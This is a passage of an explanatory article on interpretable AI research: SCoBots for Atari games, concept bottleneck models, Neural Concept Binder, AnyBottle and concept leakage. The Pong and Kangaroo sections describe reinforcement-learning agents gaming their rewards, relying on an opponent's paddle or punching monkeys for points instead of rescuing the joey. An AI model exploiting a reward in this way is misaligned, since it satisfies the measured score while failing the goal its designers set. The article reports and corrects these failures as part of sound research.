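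Their agents, called SCoBots, work in three stages. The first lists the objects on the screen with properties such as position and size. The second calculates relations, such as the distance between two objects or the speed of one. The third uses these values to choose an action. This third stage begins as a small neural network, which the researchers then convert into a decision tree, a sequence of simple tests that a person can read. In a skiing game, for instance, the agent turns right because its horizontal distance to the left flag is more than 15 pixels.

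The tree's explanation is more direct than the 2021 model's. Integrated Gradients estimates which table entries influenced a neural network, whereas the agent chooses its action by following the tests in the tree.

In the video game Pong, the agent has to hit a ball past an opponent's paddle. The tree showed that a SCoBot was positioning its paddle according to the height of the opponent's paddle and largely ignoring the ball. The opponent's paddle was a confounder that nobody had deliberately added. Relying on it worked because the game makes the opponent follow the ball, so the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle are almost perfectly correlated (99.6%).

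Ordinary agents had the same fault, but the visual maps used to explain their decisions didn't reveal it. The maps highlighted the ball and both paddles, which suggested that the agents were playing sensibly. Delfosse and colleagues then made the opponent invisible while it kept playing. Both kinds of agent had beaten the normal game, but now they played no better than random. The maps didn't show how the agents used each object, and they may also have overstated the ball's importance.

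The researchers corrected the mistake by removing the opponent from the list of objects that the SCoBot could use. The resulting agent could play with the opponent visible or invisible. In the normal game it scored 17.5 on average, about the same as the uncorrected agent (17.2).

Other games needed a change to the reward. In Kangaroo, the player is supposed to climb to a captive joey, but agents learned to stay at the bottom and punch monkeys, which earned more points. With an extra reward for moving towards the joey, the SCoBots completed the level. In the skiing game, the researchers first rewarded the agent for staying close to the flags, and it learned to stop between them. They had to add a reward for speed before it skied properly. Concepts made the new rewards easy to write, but a person could still write one that encouraged the wrong behaviour.

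Across nine Atari games, SCoBots generally scored about as well as ordinary agents or better. The human guidance did not always help, though. In Boxing, it reduced the average score from 97.1 to 69.0.

The agents also received nearly perfect object lists from the game's memory, which a robot with a camera would not have. When the researchers simulated detection errors, versions that kept the neural network instead of the tree still learned well in every game except Kangaroo. People also had to define the properties and relations in advance, and the chosen set doesn't suit every game. In Ms. Pac-Man, for example, an agent has to navigate a maze, which a list of objects and distances does not describe.

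## Finding concepts without human labels

Early concept bottleneck models (CBMs), like the 2021 neuro-symbolic model, needed people to label the concepts in the training images. Labeling takes experts a lot of time, and often nobody knows in advance which concepts a task requires. Stammer's later papers argue that a model can find useful concepts with few or no concept labels, provided that people can inspect and correct what it finds.

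### What a concept means and how a model detects it

*What's in the Bottle?* (Knab, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026) reviews more than 100 papers on CBMs, about half of them from 2025. Stammer supervised the survey jointly with Udo Schlegel. It separates two questions that earlier work often treated as one: which concepts a model uses and what they mean (concept semantics), and how the model connects each concept to patterns in the data (concept grounding). A model can have a clear concept, such as "outdoors", and still detect it badly, for instance by relying on grass.

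Developers can settle these questions in either order. In top-down methods, they start with a list of words and then find a way to detect what the words describe. Many recent systems have a language model propose the words and use CLIP, a model trained to match images with text, to score how well each word fits an image. This avoids the labelling, but Knab and colleagues point out that it may only replace one limiting assumption with another, since developers now depend on a suitable pretrained model.

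Bottom-up methods find recurring patterns first and name them afterwards. They suit tasks where people know little about the relevant concepts, but they can produce thousands of unnamed patterns, too many for anyone to check. Stammer has worked on both kinds of method. The two systems on which he is first author, Neural Concept Binder and AnyBottle, are bottom-up.

### Neural Concept Binder

Neural Concept Binder (2024) learns from unlabelled pictures in two stages. In the first, an existing encoder called SysBinder assigns objects to slots, as the 2021 model did. It also divides each slot into blocks, ideally one per property. No labels specify what the blocks should represent. SysBinder learns by rebuilding the picture from them and minimising the difference between the ​copy and the original.

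Each block contains a list of continuous numbers that a person cannot read. In the second stage, a clustering program therefore sorts the encodings from each block into groups of similar ones and numbers the groups. The system stores an average encoding and some typical examples for each group. To describe a new object, it looks up the nearest stored encoding in every block:

cᵢʲ = vₗ, where l = argminₗ d(encₗʲ, zᵢʲ)

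Here zᵢʲ is the encoding of object *i* in block *j*, encₗʲ is the *l*-th stored encoding for that block, and vₗ is that stored encoding's group number. The function *d* is the straight-line distance. The result is a list of at most 16 codes, which replaces 2,048 continuous numbers. In a code such as "A3", the letter stands for the block and the number for the group.

A code like A3 means nothing to a person until they examine it. They can ask for examples of A3, compare them with examples of another code, or see which codes lie close to it. They can also swap one block of an object for another and have the system redraw the picture. If a cube becomes a sphere, that block encodes shape. If two codes both mean purple, the person can merge them. They can also delete a misleading code or add a new one from examples, all without retraining the encoder.

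Stammer and colleagues tested the codes on Sudoku puzzles in which pictures of objects replace the digits. Objects that stand for the same digit share certain properties, so every 1 might be a yellow sphere. Example pictures show which objects stand for which digit. Each puzzle starts with 51 of its 81 cells filled. A conventional Sudoku program completes the grid, which it can do only if the model has identified all 51 pictures correctly. The table gives the percentage of puzzles solved with ten example pictures per digit.

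| Source of the object descriptions | Objects differ in shape and colour | Objects also differ in size and material |
|---|---|---|
| Correct labels | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Model trained with concept labels | 44.4 | 77.7 |
| SysBinder alone, made discrete | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Neural Concept Binder | 63.2 | 38.2 |
| The same, revised by GPT-4 | 61.8 | 27.8 |
| The same, revised by a simulated person | 70.1 | 49.0 |

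Concepts learned without labels can therefore support a task that allows no mistakes, and the clustering stage is essential to this. The comparison with the label-trained model is less certain, because Neural Concept Binder's results had a standard deviation of about 27 percentage points across three training runs, which is larger than most of the differences in the table.

Revision helped most when examples were scarce. With one example per digit, feedback from a simulated person raised the share of easier puzzles solved from 6.1% to 54.4%. The simulated person was a program that used the correct property labels to identify and delete unimportant codes. The experiment shows what well-informed feedback can achieve, but that feedback relied on human labels. GPT-4 had to judge from the pictures instead. It described them inconsistently and removed useful codes, which lowered the score on the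 harder puzzles.

People also need a few labels to connect the codes with familiar words. Given 20 labelled examples from the standard CLEVR scenes, a simple classifier recovered the objects' properties from the codes with 88.6% accuracy, compared with 79.1% from the continuous encodings. With 2,000 examples, the continuous encodings were slightly better (98.9% versus 97.3%).

The team then returned to the gray confounder from CLEVR-Hans, using a version with single-object rules. A classifier working from the codes scored 99.2% on confounded images and 79.3% on images without the confounder. Setting the codes for gray to zero and retraining the classifier reduced the problem more than penalising its explanations did, although the team tried this on only one model. A person would first have to find all the codes for gray, which in one example appeared in four blocks, and one of those codes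 also covered red.

### From artificial scenes to photographs

*Object-Centric Concept Bottlenecks* (2025), by Steinmann, Stammer and colleagues, takes a top-down approach that works on photographs. An object detector cuts out the objects, and a method based on CLIP describes the whole photograph and each cut-out with words from a general vocabulary. A linear predictor then classifies the photograph from the combined descriptions. The team tested the method on COCOLogic, a new dataset whose ten classes, such as "Pair of Pets", follow logical rules about objects. A CBM that described only the whole photograph scored 58.8%, or 60.0% when allowed as many active concepts as the object-based model. The object-based model scored 68.8% with one detector and 62.4% with another. The better detector was trained on labelled objects from COCO, the photo collection behind COCOLogic, so 62.4% is a fairer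 estimate of how the method would perform in a new domain. On SUN397, which includes many scenes such as skies and mountains, adding objects raised the score only from 74.8% to 75.3%.

### AnyBottle

*AnyBottle* (Stammer, Rao and colleagues, 2026) addresses the problem of too many concepts. The method starts with a large pool of candidates and keeps only those that a particular task needs.

The candidate concepts come from a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a model's internal activity as a large set of features, few of which are active at once. For images, there are 8,192 features. The method also needs a teacher, an opaque model that already performs the task using the same internal activity. Nobody has to label concepts, but the final model still trains on ordinary class labels.

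Each round of selection begins by measuring what the chosen concepts fail to explain. The program approximates the teacher's outputs as closely as it can with a weighted sum of those concepts, and the remainder is the residual R. It takes the inputs with the largest residuals and compares which parts of them influence the teacher and the current model. Parts that influence only the teacher are blind spots. Features that respond strongly in the blind spots of several inputs go on a shortlist, where each feature *j* receives a score:

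sⱼ = ‖cⱼᵀR‖ / (‖cⱼ‖ + ε)

The vector cⱼ holds the feature's activation on every input, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The score is high when the feature's activations follow the part of the teacher's output that is still unexplained. Dividing by ‖cⱼ‖ prevents a feature from scoring high merely because its activations are large. The program adds the feature with the highest score, retrains the model and repeats. It stops when the model is about as accurate as the teacher or when new concepts no longer help.

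On Imagenette, a set of photographs in ten classes, round 11 added a concept for toothed chains, which improved recognition of chainsaws. Round 15 added one for small spheres, which helped with golf balls.

The order in which the program found the concepts also determines how the finished model uses them. During final training, the program repeatedly picks a random cut-off and sets every later concept to zero. This technique, nested dropout, trains the model to answer from either the first few concepts or the whole list. For a new input, the model can then take concepts in order and stop once its confidence is high enough. It needed two active concepts to pass 90% confidence on one photograph of a gorilla, and 14 to reach 95% on one of a polar bear.

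Stammer and colleagues tested the method on six image datasets and two text datasets. On AG News, where the task is to sort news articles into four topics, it reached 90.4% accuracy with about 94 concepts. The teacher scored 90.5%, and a linear model with access to the whole pool of about 31,000 active features scored 90.4%. On PubMed-20k, where the task is to identify the role of a sentence in a medical abstract, the method reached 76.0% with 100 concepts, which matched the teacher and beat the 73.6% of a linear model with about 26,000 features. On photographs of skin lesions, it needed 447 concepts and still finished 2.2 percentage points below its teacher.

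The choice of teacher matters a lot. In another test on PubMed-20k, the teacher was a small language model that had not been trained for the task and scored only about 28%. AnyBottle reached 43.8%, while a linear model using all the features reached 70.9%. The features therefore contained much of the necessary information, but AnyBottle did not select it with such a poor teacher.

The selected features have no names at first. An automated agent proposes a name for each after studying the images that activate it most. The agent can also generate or edit images to test a guess, such as whether a feature responds to colour or shape. Stammer and colleagues advise that a person still check the names, ideally in an interactive process such as XIL. The agent named one feature "gas-station fuel nozzle", although several of the images that activated it probably showed chainsaw handles.

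They also advise looking for shortcuts, because an accurately named concept can still be a confounder. AnyBottle chooses concepts that reproduce the teacher's behaviour, so if the teacher relies on a confounder, the new model probably will too. A person can read 100 names far more easily than 26,000, which should make a suspicious one easier to spot. This benefit is plausible, but the experiments did not test it with people.

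### Leakage and unfaithful explanations

Even a short list of well-named concepts can mislead if the concept values carry more information than their names suggest. Suppose a model gives "yellow beak" a value of 0.91 for one species and 0.97 for another. The final predictor can use this difference to tell the species apart, while a person sees only that both birds have yellow beaks. Researchers call this leakage. In a CBM without leakage, the image *x* provides no further information about the answer *y* once the concept values *c* are known (y ⊥ x | c).

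Leakage also undermines interventions. If a person corrects the value to exactly 1, they erase the hidden signal, and the answer may change for reasons unrelated to beaks. Knab and colleagues report that continuous values are more prone to leakage than discrete ones, and that training the concept detector together with the predictor can cause it. The field has no standard test for leakage.

Neural Concept Binder uses discrete codes, which leave less room for hidden signals than the continuous values AnyBottle normally uses. Stammer and colleagues argue that leakage in AnyBottle is limited because each concept is a single non-negative number, but they did not measure the leakage, and a single number is enough to cause it in the beak example. AnyBottle can also use concepts that are either present or absent, but it then needs more of them. For a dataset with 102 kinds of flower, the number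 of concepts rose from 166 to 335.

An explanation can be unfaithful even without leakage. The predictor in a CBM uses the displayed concept values, but the detector may have produced them from the wrong evidence, for example by inferring "outdoors" from grass. *Object-Centric Concept Bottlenecks* cites a 2025 study by Debole and colleagues, who found that CBMs supervised by vision-language models can perform well even when their concepts agree poorly with expert annotations.

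AnyBottle measures concept quality by checking whether the images that activate a concept most strongly resemble one another, so a concept that consistently responds to a confounder could still score well. Tests with people would be more informative, but Knab and colleagues found few of them. These often assess whether concept names are meaningful, and less often whether people can use the explanations to make decisions or find faults.

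### Does intelligibility cost accuracy?

A CBM loses accuracy when its concepts leave out something the task requires. Developers can add concepts or use a more complex predictor, but either change makes the model harder to understand. Knab and colleagues describe a "persistent" trade-off between accuracy and interpretability in models designed to be fully interpretable, and treat managing it as a central issue for CBMs. Stammer, by contrast, expects compositionality to reconcile accuracy with interpretability.

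The photograph experiments give this view some support. Dividing a scene into objects improved accuracy on COCOLogic far more than adding concepts for the whole image did, and it allowed a separate description of each object. But the comparison was with other CBMs, so it does not show that the method can match an opaque model. The trade-off also remained within the method. Summing the objects' concept values, or taking the highest, generally gave better accuracy than listing each object separately, but it discarded the information about which object had which concept.

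AnyBottle is stronger evidence that an intelligible model can be accurate, since it matched or nearly matched its teacher on most datasets. But its accuracy comes from careful selection, and its predictor simply adds up a flat list of concepts, so the result provides little evidence about compositionality. The teachers were also mostly small networks trained on top of a frozen model, which are easier to match than the best system available for a task.

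The survey suggests that composition has drawbacks too. As a model represents more objects, relations and levels of detail, the number of possible combinations grows exponentially, and a person has more to inspect. Knab and colleagues propose using an opaque model for routine work and switching to a concept bottleneck, tied closely to that model's internal activity, when someone needs an explanation. This would limit the loss of accuracy to those cases, but it would be useful only if the bottleneck faithfully represented the opaque model.

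Two joint papers from 2026, listed on Stammer's homepage, extend the search for suitable building blocks to language and vision-language models. *ActivationReasoning*, with Lukas Helff as first author, applies logical reasoning to a model's internal activations, using logical propositions as building blocks. *Synthesizing Visual Concepts as Vision-Language Programs*, led by Antonia Wüst, expresses visual concepts as programs. Unlike a list of concept scores, a program can represent how several simple concepts combine, but the right program is hard to find because the number of candidates is exponentially large.

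The puzzles in *Bongard in Wonderland* require this kind of combination. Each shows two groups of pictures, and the solver must state the rule that separates them. In 2025, Wüst, Stammer and colleagues reported failures in the vision-language models they tested, but current models may not have the same limits.
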